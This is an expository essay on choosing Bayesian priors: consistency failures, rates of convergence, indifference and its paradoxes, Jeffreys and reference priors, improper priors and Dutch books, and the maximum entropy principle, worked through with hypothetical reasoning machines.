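A prior is consistent at a given truth if, with probability 1, data generated by that truth will concentrate the posterior around it. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, a prior is consistent at every truth whose neighbourhoods all have positive prior probability, but this condition is not enough when there are infinitely many. In 1963, Freedman constructed a counterexample in which the observations are whole numbers and the true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4, such as the number of uses a device survives if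 it has a 1/4 chance of breaking at each. His prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this truth, yet the posterior converges on the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. Such failures are possible because two distributions can be close on all the common outcomes and still differ by a large factor on rare ones. A distribution near the truth may give almost no probability to some large number, and the distribution's likelihood falls sharply when that number is observed.

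Many Bayesians replied that nobody would use a prior like that, so Diaconis and Freedman looked at priors that practising statisticians had recommended. In one example, a statistician measures a quantity with random errors whose distribution is symmetric around zero but otherwise unknown. She uses a normal prior for the quantity and a Dirichlet prior, a standard construction, for the error distribution. For certain error distributions with three peaks, her estimate settles a fixed distance above or below the true value, with about equal probability. The average of the measurements would have converged on the true value.

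By an older theorem of Joseph Doob's, a prior is consistent for almost every truth, but "almost every" is again defined by the prior's own measure, so the theorem doesn't exclude such failures. Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, considers this entirely satisfactory if nature draws the truth at random from a known distribution that serves as the prior. But a statistician who chose the prior because it makes the calculations convenient needs to know for which truths it is inconsistent.

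One remedy, which Freedman proposed for whole-number data, is a prior that gives the first outcome a random fraction of the total probability, the second a random fraction of what remains, and so on. Under mild conditions these priors are consistent everywhere, and a reasoner can set the probabilities of the first few outcomes almost as she likes before the random division begins. But she has to choose such a prior deliberately, because being coherent and open-minded doesn't guarantee that she will have one.

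In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) turns these results into an objection to Bayesianism ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). He considers a reasoner who sees the binary digits of a number one at a time and has to judge whether the number is rational. Whatever her prior, there are infinitely many sequences on which she will never reach the right answer, and if she is open-minded in a natural sense, these sequences are typical. Yet she gives probability zero to failing, just as she would when estimating the bias of a coin. Belot thinks a theory of rationality should not require this arrogance.

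Here a result is "typical" if the exceptions form a meagre set, one built from countably many pieces that are each too sparse to fill any region. Belot notes that a meagre set of numbers between 0 and 1 can have the full length of the interval, so typical failure need not be probable under any particular prior. Some Bayesians avoid his conclusion by giving up countable additivity, the assumption that probabilities still add up over infinitely many exclusive possibilities. Cisewski and colleagues defended Bayesianism in 2018 by attacking the conditions behind the argument, but Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that these conditions are stronger than any Belot endorses. Whoever is right about rationality, a machine's certainty that it will learn the truth gives its builder no evidence that it will, because that certainty is a consequence of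 its prior.

### How much evidence is enough?

Even where convergence is guaranteed, it may take a long time. Suppose the device's true success rate is 0.75 and the only rival hypothesis is 0.5. It is convenient to measure evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis. A success is worth log₂(0.75/0.5) = 0.585 bits in favour of the truth, and a failure is worth log₂(0.25/0.5) = −1 bit. The average per trial is

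0.75 × 0.585 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.189 bits.

Prior odds of a million to one against the true hypothesis equal log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 bits. At 0.189 bits per trial, offsetting them takes about 106 trials. The number of trials grows slowly with the odds but very quickly as the two hypotheses become more similar.

| True rate, against a rival of 0.5 | Bits per trial | Trials to offset 10 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
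|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.714 | 5 | 14 | 28 |
| 0.75 | 0.189 | 18 | 53 | 106 |
| 0.55 | 0.0072 | 460 | 1,380 | 2,760 |

These trials only bring the odds back to even. With a true rate of 0.75, reaching 99 to 1 in favour of the truth takes about 35 more on average. The first 106 trials yield an average of 20 bits of evidence, with a standard deviation of about 7 bits, so an unlucky machine could need many more trials.

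When the unknown can take any value, beliefs take even longer to merge fully. QuantEcon simulated two reasoners with opposite priors about a coin's bias, Beta(1,8) and Beta(8,1), and drew each coin's bias from the first reasoner's prior. The average distance between their beliefs was still 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000.

Sterkenburg measures a forecaster's errors by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If a mixture of hypotheses gives one of them a weight w, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's own by at most −log w. A weight of one in a million therefore adds at most about 20 bits of loss over the whole future, on any sequence, which is modest for a machine that makes thousands of small forecasts.

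Eventual agreement doesn't help someone who has to decide now. Suppose the operator has his 75 percent threshold because he gains $1 if the device works and loses $3 if it fails. After three successes, machine A's probability gives an expected gain of $0.20 and machine B's an expected loss of $0.74. Machine A reached the threshold after two successes, but machine B will reach it only after twenty in a row. An operator who can wait for twenty runs need not care much which machine he owns. If the device is for a single use, or if one failure would be a disaster, he has to act on the prior he has. A pessimistic prior may even prevent the later agreement, because a machine that never runs the device collects no evidence about it.

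### What the data cannot reach

The machines so far have all interpreted the data in the same way, because they derive their likelihoods from the same success rate. If reasoners interpret the data differently, their credences can diverge on the same evidence. Nielsen and Stewart give an example with a coin, which can be adapted to a sensor. Two machines must judge whether a part is sound, and both start with a credence of 0.5 that it is. The sensor's reports are always true if it is wired correctly and always false if it is wired backwards. One machine has a credence of 0.9 that the wiring is correct, and the other has a credence of 0.1. When the sensor reports that the part is sound, both machines conditionalize and are coherent, but the first machine's credence in soundness rises to 0.9 while the second's falls to 0.1.

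In general, evidence E drives two reasoners apart on a hypothesis H when

P₁(E | H) / P₁(E | not H) < 1 < P₂(E | H) / P₂(E | not H),

where P₁ is the reasoner with the lower credence in H, or either of them if they start out equal. Psychologists have found people on both sides of the death penalty debate growing more confident after reading the same mixed studies, and some concluded that no sound method of reasoning could produce this. The inequality shows that it can, though not that these people were reasoning soundly.

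More reports from the same sensor would not settle the machines' disagreement about the part, because both machines now make the same prediction for every later report. This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which applies to questions that the evidence would eventually settle. Biased news sources may have a similar effect. Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, finds that when Bayesians disagree about the bias in public information, their opinions can remain different or diverge further, however much of it they receive. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, shows that public information can persistently polarize Bayesians on every issue at once. A different kind of evidence may resolve such disputes; in the sensor's case, somebody could inspect the wiring.

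Evidence thus removes disagreements like the one between machines A and B. They interpreted the data in the same way, neither had ruled out a possibility the other allowed, and they had 400 runs to settle a question that the runs could answer. Evidence does not remove disagreements about possibilities that one side gave probability zero, about questions the data do not bear on, or about what to do before the data arrive. A subjectivist who relies on convergence therefore needs constraints on priors beyond coherence, though these are much weaker than the objectivist's demand for a single correct prior.

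## Can ignorance be written down as a prior?

If the same information calls for the same prior, there should be a correct prior for a reasoner who has no information about the question. The oldest rule for finding it is the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probability when there is no known reason to favour one of them. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, credits Keynes with the name and notes that people have applied the rule successfully to problems from coin flips to statistical mechanics. The rule also leads to contradictions, and most later proposals for an "objective" prior are attempts to remove them.

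### Where indifference works

The principle works best when there are finitely many cases and a real symmetry between them, as with the symmetrical-looking die from earlier. Renumbering the die's faces would leave the reasoner's information unchanged, so a prior that favoured the face marked 3 would now favour a different face for no reason. The only prior that stays the same under every renumbering gives each face 1/6.

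In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) applies the same argument to poker. A question about poker hands doesn't specify the order of the cards before the shuffle, so the answer must not depend on it, and people bet money on the resulting odds. He also cites the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who predicted the viscosity of gases by judging which molecular arrangements were equally possible. One of Maxwell's predictions seemed to contradict common sense until experiments confirmed it.

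The symmetry in these cases is in what the reasoner knows. A loaded die may look regular, and Jaynes accepts that having no reason to prefer one event does not make the events occur equally often. The maximum entropy principle extends indifference to cases where the reasoner knows something, such as the die's average score, though the resulting probabilities can also depend on how the reasoner divides up the outcomes.

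### The cube factory

Continuous quantities cause more serious trouble. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* illustrates this with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes of different sizes. Suppose the sides are between 0 and 1 cm long and the reasoner knows nothing else. If it spreads its credence evenly over side lengths, it assigns a probability of 1/2 to the next cube having a side of at most 1/2 cm.

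But the volumes are also between 0 and 1 cubic centimetre, and a cube with a side of 1/2 cm has a volume of 1/8. If the reasoner spreads its credence evenly over volumes, the probability is 1/8. Spreading it evenly over the area of a face gives 1/4. All three numbers are probabilities of the same event, so a coherent reasoner can adopt only one, but the principle of indifference supports each equally well. Schwarz says that the principle gives equal probability to propositions that are similar in some respect, and that the tricky part is explaining what counts as similar.

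Machine A has the same problem. Its builders gave it a uniform prior over the device's success rate θ, but they knew no more about θ than about θ², the chance that the device works twice in a row, so they could have made the prior uniform over θ² instead. That is a Beta(2,1) prior over θ, and it gives the first run a success probability of 2/3 instead of 1/2.

### Indifference between problems

Jaynes agreed that intuition is a bad guide to which events are equally possible. He proposed being indifferent between whole problems rather than between events. If two versions of a problem differ only in ways the reasoner knows nothing about, the reasoner has the same prior information in both and should assign both the same prior. The changes that turn one version into another form a transformation group.

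His most useful example is a scale parameter, such as the standard deviation σ of a set of measurement errors. Suppose one analyst works in inches and another in centimetres, so that the second analyst's value is aσ, with a = 2.54. If their prior densities are f and g, the rules of probability require f(σ) = a g(aσ), because both describe the same errors. If neither analyst knows anything about the size of the errors, they are in the same state of knowledge, so f and g must be the same function:

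f(σ) = a f(aσ) for every a > 0.

Setting σ = 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a, so the density must be proportional to 1/σ. This prior gives the range from 1 to 10 the same weight as the range from 10 to 100.

A density of this form would also make the cube factory's answers agree, because a density proportional to 1/L for the side L implies one proportional to 1/V for the volume V. If the smallest possible side is 0.01 cm, the probability of a side of at most 1/2 cm is ln 50 / ln 100, or about 0.85, whether calculated from the side or the volume. However, the probability rises to 0.90 if the smallest side is 0.001 cm, and it is undefined if there is no smallest side, because the total weight is then infinite. The factory's upper limit of 1 cm is also a fact about scale, so strictly speaking the reasoner is not ignorant in the way Jaynes's argument requires.

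For a success rate, Jaynes imagined a large population of people with conflicting opinions about θ. Everyone then receives the same new evidence, which multiplies each person's odds on success by the same factor. He called the population completely ignorant if the overall spread of opinions is the same after the evidence as before. The only density with this property is proportional to

1 / (θ(1 − θ)),

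which puts nearly all its weight close to 0 and 1. Jaynes thought this matched scientific practice. A chemist who finds a jar of an unlabelled compound and sees one small sample dissolve in water concludes that the rest will dissolve too, whereas machine A's uniform prior would give the next sample a probability of only 2/3. On Jaynes's account, the uniform prior is suitable for someone who already knows that both success and failure are possible.

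The distinction is sensible, but it makes the ignorance prior dangerous for a machine to use. A device that sometimes fails is unlike a chemical compound, yet after one success the density would put nearly all its weight on a success rate of 1. To avoid this, the builder has to know which kind of problem the machine faces, and that knowledge is already prior information.

### Straws, darts and spinners

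Jaynes's boldest claim was about a puzzle that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. Somebody draws a chord at random across a circle. What is the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? There are at least three answers:

- 1/2, if the distance from the centre of the circle to the chord's midpoint is uniform. The chord is longer than the side whenever this distance is less than half the radius.
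- 1/3, if one end of the chord is fixed and the angle at which it crosses the circle is uniform.
- 1/4, if the midpoint is uniform over the circle's area, because the inner circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area.

Most authors concluded that "at random" was too vague for the question to have an answer, but Jaynes argued that the details Bertrand left out determine the answer. Bertrand did not specify which way the observer faces, how large the circle is or where it lies, so a solution must not depend on any of these. If direction and size make no difference, the probability that the chord's midpoint lies within a fraction x of the radius must be x^q for some positive q. This rules out the assumption behind 1/3, but allows q = 1, which gives 1/2, and q = 2, which gives 1/4. Jaynes then pictured long straws falling on the floor and required the probabilities to stay the same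 if the circle moved slightly, a condition that only q = 1 satisfies.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested the prediction by tossing broom straws onto a five-inch circle. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted it very closely. He had expected this, because a person who can't be sure of hitting the circle certainly lacks the skill to produce different patterns of chords on it and on a circle next to it.

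Drory objects that the experiment does not confirm an independent argument, because Jaynes was already assuming straws when he decided what moving the circle would mean. If the experimenter instead throws a dart and draws the chord whose midpoint is where the dart lands, moving the circle changes the chord but not the landing point, and the same requirement gives q = 2 and an answer of 1/4. Or the experimenter can spin a needle at the centre to choose a point on the circumference, then spin it again at that point to choose the chord's direction. The circle's size and position do not affect this procedure, and indifference about which way the experimenter faces at each spin gives 1/3. All three of Bertrand's answers therefore follow from the same symmetries.

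Drory's objection seems decisive against the claim that Bertrand's wording has a unique solution, although it does not affect the prediction about straws. Jaynes admitted that his method fails on another old puzzle, in which a mixture of wine and water is known to be at least half wine and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. A uniform prior over the fraction of wine gives 1/2, while a uniform prior over the ratio of water to wine gives 1/3. Jaynes suspected that this problem leaves so much unspecified that no prior can satisfy all the invariances at once.

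### Jeffreys's prior

The British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys found a rule for deriving a prior from the likelihood alone, without a list of symmetries. Jeffreys's prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information I(θ), which measures how sharply the data are expected to distinguish θ from nearby values. I(θ) is the squared slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ, averaged over the possible data.

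For one run of the device, let x be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood is x log θ + (1 − x) log(1 − θ), so its slope is 1/θ after a success and −1/(1 − θ) after a failure. These have probabilities θ and 1 − θ, and therefore

I(θ) = θ × 1/θ² + (1 − θ) × 1/(1 − θ)² = 1 / (θ(1 − θ)).

Any fixed number of runs n only multiplies this by n. The square root is proportional to θ^(−1/2) (1 − θ)^(−1/2), which gives a Beta(1/2,1/2) distribution. This distribution assigns a probability of about 0.20 each to rates below 0.1 and rates above 0.9, whereas the uniform prior assigns 0.10 to each.

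Jeffreys's rule gives consistent answers however the parameter is expressed. If φ is another way of expressing θ, such as θ², the slope with respect to φ is the slope with respect to θ multiplied by dθ/dφ. The square root of the information therefore changes by the factor that the rules of probability require for a density, so a builder who applies the rule to θ² gets the same forecasts as one who applies it to θ. The rule does not apply to the cube factory, because that puzzle has no data and so no likelihood.

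After ten successes in ten runs, machine A's uniform prior gives the next run a success probability of 11/12, or 0.917, while Jeffreys's prior gives 10.5/11, or 0.955. The difference matters more with less data. A machine with Jeffreys's prior reaches the operator's 75 percent threshold after one success, while machine A needs two.

### A prior that depends on when the experiment stops

Jeffreys's rule averages over all the data that could have occurred, so the prior depends on the experiment's design. Suppose the operator intends to run the device until it first fails instead of running it ten times. The expected number of runs is then 1/(1 − θ), so the Fisher information becomes 1/(θ(1 − θ)²). The prior is now proportional to θ^(−1/2) (1 − θ)^(−1), which puts much more weight near a success rate of 1.

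Suppose that in both cases the device succeeds nine times and then fails. The likelihood is θ⁹(1 − θ) under either plan, but the forecasts for the next run differ.

| Prior | After 1 success | After 10 successes | After 9 successes and then a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.667 | 0.917 | 0.833 |
| Jeffreys, number of runs fixed in advance | 0.750 | 0.955 | 0.864 |
| Jeffreys, run until the first failure | undefined | undefined | 0.905 |
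| Jaynes's ignorance prior | undefined | undefined | 0.900 |

This dependence on the stopping rule troubles many Bayesians because they accept the likelihood principle, which holds that everything an experiment reveals about an unknown is in the likelihood of the data that actually occurred. One attraction of their approach is that an experimenter's private intentions about when to stop don't affect the conclusions, but with Jeffreys's prior they do. The prior also hardly seems to represent knowledge about the device, since the operator's plans contain no information about how reliable the device is. If the operator changes his mind halfway through, the reasoning system would have to revise the prior it started with before the first run.

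A defender can reply that the prior is meant to let the data from a particular experiment have as much influence as possible, not to represent anyone's belief, so it naturally depends on the experiment. José Bernardo's reference priors, the standard for scientific reports mentioned earlier, follow this idea. For each candidate prior, one calculates how much information many repetitions of the experiment would be expected to add, measured by the average logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior density. The reference prior is, roughly, the candidate with the largest expected gain.

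With one continuous unknown and a well-behaved model, the reference prior is the same as Jeffreys's. With several unknowns, the analyst first ranks them by importance. For normally distributed measurements with unknown mean and standard deviation σ, Jeffreys's general rule gives a prior proportional to 1/σ², while the usual reference prior, like the one from Jaynes's transformation groups, is proportional to 1/σ. In some models, ranking the unknowns differently changes the reference prior, so an analyst may use different priors for two questions about the same data. This is acceptable if the prior is only a convention for reporting results, but awkward for a machine that needs a single set of credences to act on.

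### Priors that do not add up to 1

Several of these priors are improper, meaning their total weight is infinite and no rescaling can make it 1. Examples are 1/σ and Jaynes's prior for a success rate. Statisticians still use them in Bayes's theorem, and the posterior is often proper. Jaynes's prior gives a proper posterior once there has been at least one success and one failure, which is why some entries in the table are undefined. Jaynes thought the infinite total came from idealizing the problem. In practice the symmetry holds only over a limited range, since no real problem would stay the same if it were moved from St. Louis to the Andromeda nebula.

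Coherence protects a reasoner from a Dutch book, but an improper prior is not a probability distribution, so that guarantee does not apply. Eaton and Freedman, in *Dutch book against some ‘objective’ priors* (2004), show that a reasoner who uses an improper prior can be open to a Dutch book. Their statistician observes several items, each with two or more measured features, and has to predict the features of the next item. The measurements are normal with mean zero and an unknown covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Jeffreys recommended an improper prior for this problem, and several textbooks adopted it.

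The smallest case has two features and two observed items. A ticket pays $1 if the square of the next item's first feature is greater than the sum of the squares of that feature in the two observed items. Whatever the covariance matrix is, the probability that the ticket pays is 1 − 1/√2, or about 29 percent. Yet the predictive distribution from Jeffreys's prior always gives a probability of exactly 50 percent. A gambler who knows this can sell the statistician the ticket for 50 cents and expect to make about 21 cents.

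This Dutch book is weaker than the one against incoherent credences, because the gambler gains only in expectation and the ticket will sometimes pay out. Eaton and Freedman acknowledge that some people regard this extension of de Finetti's argument as minor and others as subversive. But a machine that trades repeatedly on such prices will almost certainly lose money in the long run. A proper prior could not be exploited this way, because the gambler's expected gain would average to zero over that prior and so could not be positive for every covariance matrix.

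Not every improper prior has this problem. With only one feature, the predictive distribution matches the true chances, so the bet is no longer available. Eaton and Freedman also report earlier work by Eaton and William Sudderth, in which some kinds of symmetry always allow at least one invariant prediction that is safe from a Dutch book. But a prior with appealing symmetry and an eminent advocate can still give systematically wrong probabilities, so a builder would have to check each model separately.

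### The dispute among statisticians

The statistician James Berger knew about such difficulties and still defended the objective approach. In *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, Berger (2004) argues that statisticians should use formal objective methods with confidence but be more careful about casual ones. The final version appeared in 2006 in the journal *Bayesian Analysis*, which also published Michael Goldstein's case for the subjective approach and other statisticians' comments on both.

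Fienberg (2006) compared objective Bayes to the search for the Holy Grail. I. J. Good had counted 46,656 varieties of Bayesians, and Fienberg thought there were now at least as many varieties of *objective* Bayesians, each looking for a perfect prior. He thought every method fails in some important way because none has a true normative foundation. He cited Eaton and Freedman's Dutch book, and he objected to a family of default priors for tables of counts because they depend on the likelihood, as Jeffreys's prior does.

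Berger replied that people who call themselves subjectivists often do not practise subjectivism. In the passage that Error Statistics' *Irony and Bad Faith* (2012) reproduces, he complains of self-described subjectivists who use vague priors that specialists know to be terrible, then treat the label as a defence against criticism. He adds that in his more provocative moments he claims that "the only true subjectivists are the objective Bayesians". He has a point, since a statistician who unthinkingly types in a convenient prior has not expressed her beliefs, while experts have at least looked for faults in a formal default. This is a reason to study defaults carefully, but it does not show that any of them is the uniquely correct description of ignorance.

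In *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, Gelman and Hennig (2015) propose replacing the word "objectivity" with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and "subjectivity" with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. These virtues are not opposed, so one analysis can aim at all of them. They also point out that the prior is only one of many choices in an analysis. Analysts also decide which data to include, which model to fit and how to treat outliers, and people seldom call those decisions subjective.

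Under their proposal, a statistician who sets some quantity to 2.5 should explain how that value serves the purpose of the analysis, rather than defend it merely as her belief. If other values would be as reasonable, she should also report what happens with those. Gelman and Hennig admit that the virtues can conflict, as when consensus would require ignoring a legitimate point of view, and they offer no formula for such cases. For the device, their advice would mean giving the operator the forecasts from both the uniform prior and Jeffreys's. After ten successes, the forecasts would be 0.917 and 0.955, and he could go ahead on either because both meet his threshold of 0.75. After one success, they would be 0.67 and 0.75. Only the second meets the threshold, so he would know that his decision depended on the prior.

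## How does maximum entropy choose a prior?

Jeffreys's prior and Jaynes's transformation groups are for a reasoner who knows almost nothing about the question. More often, a reasoner knows something, such as the average of a quantity, but not enough to determine a whole distribution. Jaynes introduced the maximum entropy principle for such cases in 1957. Under this principle, the reasoner adopts the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the available information.

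### Entropy as a measure of uncertainty

Entropy comes from the theory of communication that the American mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, which is 1 bit for heads on a fair coin, about 3.3 bits for an event with a probability of 0.1, and nothing for a certainty. Entropy is the average surprise,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because tails is surprising but rare. A fair die has log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits, which is the most that any distribution over six outcomes can have.

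Shannon showed that this formula, −Σ p log p, is the only one that meets three requirements for a measure of uncertainty, apart from the choice of unit. A small change in the probabilities should change the measure only slightly. The measure should grow with the number of outcomes when they are all equally probable. When someone learns the outcome in stages, the uncertainty resolved at each stage should add up to the total. For example, hearing whether a die roll is odd or even resolves 1 bit, and then hearing which of the three remaining faces came up resolves log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The total is 2.585 bits again.

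Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on their values. A die that shows only one or six, with equal probability, has an entropy of 1 bit. So does a die that shows only three or four, with equal probability, although the first die's rolls vary much more.

### The procedure

To apply the principle, a reasoner takes three steps:

1. List the possible outcomes.
2. Write the available information as constraints on their probabilities.
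3. Find the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the constraints.

The second step limits the kind of information the method can use. Jaynes calls information testable if, for any proposed distribution, there is a procedure that determines whether the distribution agrees with it. An example is "There is at least a 90 percent probability that θ is above 10". Jaynes knew of no method that could use untestable information such as "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that θ might be greater than 100", even if Jones is an excellent judge of such things.

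The third step is meant to keep the reasoner cautious. According to *Why maximize entropy?*, a reasoner should draw only the conclusions that the constraints force on it. Williamson and Landes (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, ask for similar caution in their norm of equivocation, which covers the basic propositions that the reasoner can express. This aim doesn't show that entropy is the right way to measure caution.

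### A die with an expected roll of 5

Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, works through the case of a die about which a reasoner knows only that it has six faces and that its expected roll is 5, instead of the usual 3.5. The constraints are

Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ i pᵢ = 5,

where i runs from 1 to 6. Many distributions satisfy both. To find the one with the highest entropy, we add each constraint to the entropy, multiplied by an unknown number called a Lagrange multiplier:

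L = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + α(Σ pᵢ − 1) + λ(Σ i pᵢ − 5).

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

−ln pᵢ − 1 + α + λi = 0, so pᵢ = e^(α−1) × e^(λi).

The first factor is the same for every face, and it must make the probabilities add up to 1. This gives

pᵢ = e^(λi) / Z, where Z = e^λ + e^(2λ) + … + e^(6λ).

Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so this solution is the only maximum. Each face is e^λ times as probable as the face numbered one lower. Without the second constraint, λ would be zero and every face would have probability 1/6, so the principle of indifference is a special case of maximum entropy. If the constraints fix the averages of several functions f₁, f₂, …, the same steps give probabilities proportional to exp(λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + …).

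λ has no simple formula, but a computer can find it quickly with Newton's method. The expected roll increases with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the roll, so each step divides the gap between the target and the current expected roll by the current variance, then adds the result to λ. At the starting guess of λ = 0, the expected roll is 3.5, which is 1.5 below the target, and the variance is 2.917, so the next guess is 1.5/2.917, or 0.514. This raises the expected roll to 4.80. The next guess, 0.620, raises it to 4.98, and the one after that, 0.6295, is accurate to three decimal places. Each face is then about 1.877 times as probable as the one below it.

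The first row of the table gives the result. The other rows are distributions that also have an expected roll of 5.

| Distribution | One | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.136 | 0.255 | 0.478 | 1.97 |
| Fair with probability 0.4, otherwise always six | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.667 | 1.69 |
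| Four, five and six equally likely | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.58 |
| Always five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two distributions rule out several faces, though nothing in the reasoner's information excludes them. The second distribution allows every face, but its entropy is below the maximum.

Jaynes points out two practical advantages of the method. First, redundant information doesn't change the result. If someone adds that the probability of a six is 0.478, the new constraint gets a multiplier of zero. Second, the reasoner can detect contradictory information because the equations then have no solution. This would happen if the expected roll were 5 and the die never landed above four.

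### Continuous quantities and the base measure

If the unknown is continuous, such as the device's success rate θ, the obvious formula for entropy is −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx. Maximizing it over θ leads to different beliefs than maximizing it over θ², which is the same fault the principle of indifference has in the cube factory.

Jaynes repaired the formula by starting with a finite set of points, where entropy is well defined, and letting the points become denser. In the limit the entropy becomes

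H = −∫ p(x) log( p(x) / m(x) ) dx.

The base measure m(x) describes how densely the points fill each part of the range. A change of variable multiplies p and m by the same factor, so the result no longer depends on how we express the unknown. The maximum entropy density is now m(x) times the exponential of a weighted sum of the constrained functions, rescaled to integrate to 1.

Without constraints, however, the solution is proportional to the base measure m(x). The base measure is therefore already a prior for ignorance, and the maximum entropy principle can't supply it. Jaynes acknowledges this and uses transformation groups to find the base measure, so his method for continuous quantities has the same difficulties as they do.

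The choice of base measure can affect forecasts even when the constraint is informative. Suppose the constraint is that the expected success rate of the device is 0.75. With a uniform base measure, the maximum entropy density is proportional to e^(3.59θ). With Jeffreys's prior as the base measure, it is proportional to θ^(−1/2) (1 − θ)^(−1/2) e^(2.32θ). Both give the first run a success probability of 0.75, as the constraint requires. But after one success, the probability that the next run succeeds is 0.81 under the first density and 0.86 under the second. Jaynes's own ignorance prior for a success rate, 1/(θ(1 − θ)), cannot serve as the base measure here, because it is improper and its total weight stays infinite when it is multiplied by an exponential.

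### Choosing a prior and revising one

The formula with a base measure is closely related to relative entropy, which measures how far a distribution p departs from another distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The relative entropy D(p‖q) is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. If q gives n outcomes equal probability, then D(p‖q) = log n − H(p), so maximizing the entropy of p keeps it as close as possible to the uniform distribution.

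A reasoner can use this in two ways. The first is to choose a prior and then update it on data by Bayes's theorem. Jaynes's example is an impurity atom that may occupy any of many sites x along a line in a crystal. X-ray experiments have shown that the average of cos(kx) for such atoms is 0.3, for a known constant k. He maximizes entropy subject to this average and gets a prior proportional to e^(0.63 cos(kx)). He then imagines firing neutrons at the crystal, each of which bounces back with probability sin²(kx). The number that bounce back is data with a likelihood, so he can use it to update the prior by Bayes's theorem. The prior gives the first neutron a 0.48 probability of bouncing back, compared with 0.50 under a uniform prior. If the measured average had been 0.95, the probability would have been only 0.09. The stronger the constraint, the further the prior is from uniform.

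The second use is to revise an existing distribution. When a reasoner with distribution q learns a new constraint, it adopts the distribution that satisfies the constraint and has the smallest relative entropy to q. Suppose the reasoner believes that a die is loaded, with a probability of 0.5 for six and 0.1 for each other face, and then learns that the expected roll is 5. It multiplies the old probability of each face i by e^(λi) and rescales. The probability of a six rises to 0.62, whereas a uniform starting distribution would have given 0.48.

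If the new information is that an event E has occurred, minimizing relative entropy gives the same result as conditionalization. For any p that gives E probability 1, D(p‖q) equals the relative entropy of p to q(· | E) plus a term that doesn't depend on p. D(p‖q) is therefore smallest when p is q(· | E). Whether the two methods agree for other kinds of information is disputed.

A constraint such as "the expected roll is 5" is a statement about a probability distribution, while data such as "a hundred rolls had an average of 5" describe something that happened. In a 1979 passage quoted in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (Foley and Scharfenaker, 2024), Jaynes held that the first can serve as a constraint but not as evidence in Bayes's theorem, because it does not describe an event, and that the second is evidence but not a constraint. Foley and Scharfenaker think his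 account of how maximum entropy and Bayesian inference fit together was incomplete. They start from a prior over possible frequency distributions that favours those with high entropy. Constraints then lower or remove the prior probability of distributions that violate them, and observations enter through the likelihood. Maximum entropy becomes a special case of Bayesian inference in which nearly all the prior's weight is close to one distribution.

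In practice, the constraints usually come from data. Scientists commonly set an expectation equal to an observed average, although Uffink (1996) notes in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* that there are other ways to construct a constraint from the same data.

### Counting sequences

One defence of the principle makes no appeal to uncertainty or caution. Imagine rolling the die 100 times and getting an average of exactly 5. Many different sequences have this average, and we can count how many of them produce each set of frequencies. If face i comes up nᵢ times, the number of sequences is

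W = 100! / (n₁! n₂! n₃! n₄! n₅! n₆!).

Rounding the maximum entropy probabilities to whole numbers gives 2 ones, 4 twos, 7 threes, 14 fours, 25 fives and 48 sixes, which still average 5. About 2.3 × 10⁵⁵ sequences have these frequencies, more than five billion times as many as the roughly 4.2 × 10⁴⁵ that have 33 fours, 34 fives and 33 sixes.

Jaynes proves that this holds in general. For M repetitions, (1/M) log W approaches the entropy of the frequencies as M grows, so the frequencies that can occur in the most ways are those that maximize entropy, whatever the testable information is. If the maximum entropy is H and another set of frequencies has entropy H′, the ratio of the number of sequences with the first set to the number with the second grows roughly as e^(M(H − H′)). Yu describes a Bayesian version due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A reasoner starts with equal credence in every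 long sequence of rolls and drops those whose average isn't close to 5. In the remaining sequences, the frequencies approach the six probabilities in the first row of the table. However, a 1971 theorem by Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony has raised doubts about what this agreement proves.

Forecasting from a count of sequences requires assuming that the sequences are equally probable to begin with. For the device, this assumption gives machine C's prior, which treats every record of successes and failures as equally probable. Jaynes derives a more general result. If a reasoner knows only the expected number of successes in n runs, maximizing entropy over all 2ⁿ records makes the runs independent, each with the same known probability of success. He considers this a merit, since a reasoner who has no information about correlations should not assume any. But it also means that the reasoner,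 like machine C, learns nothing about later runs from earlier ones.

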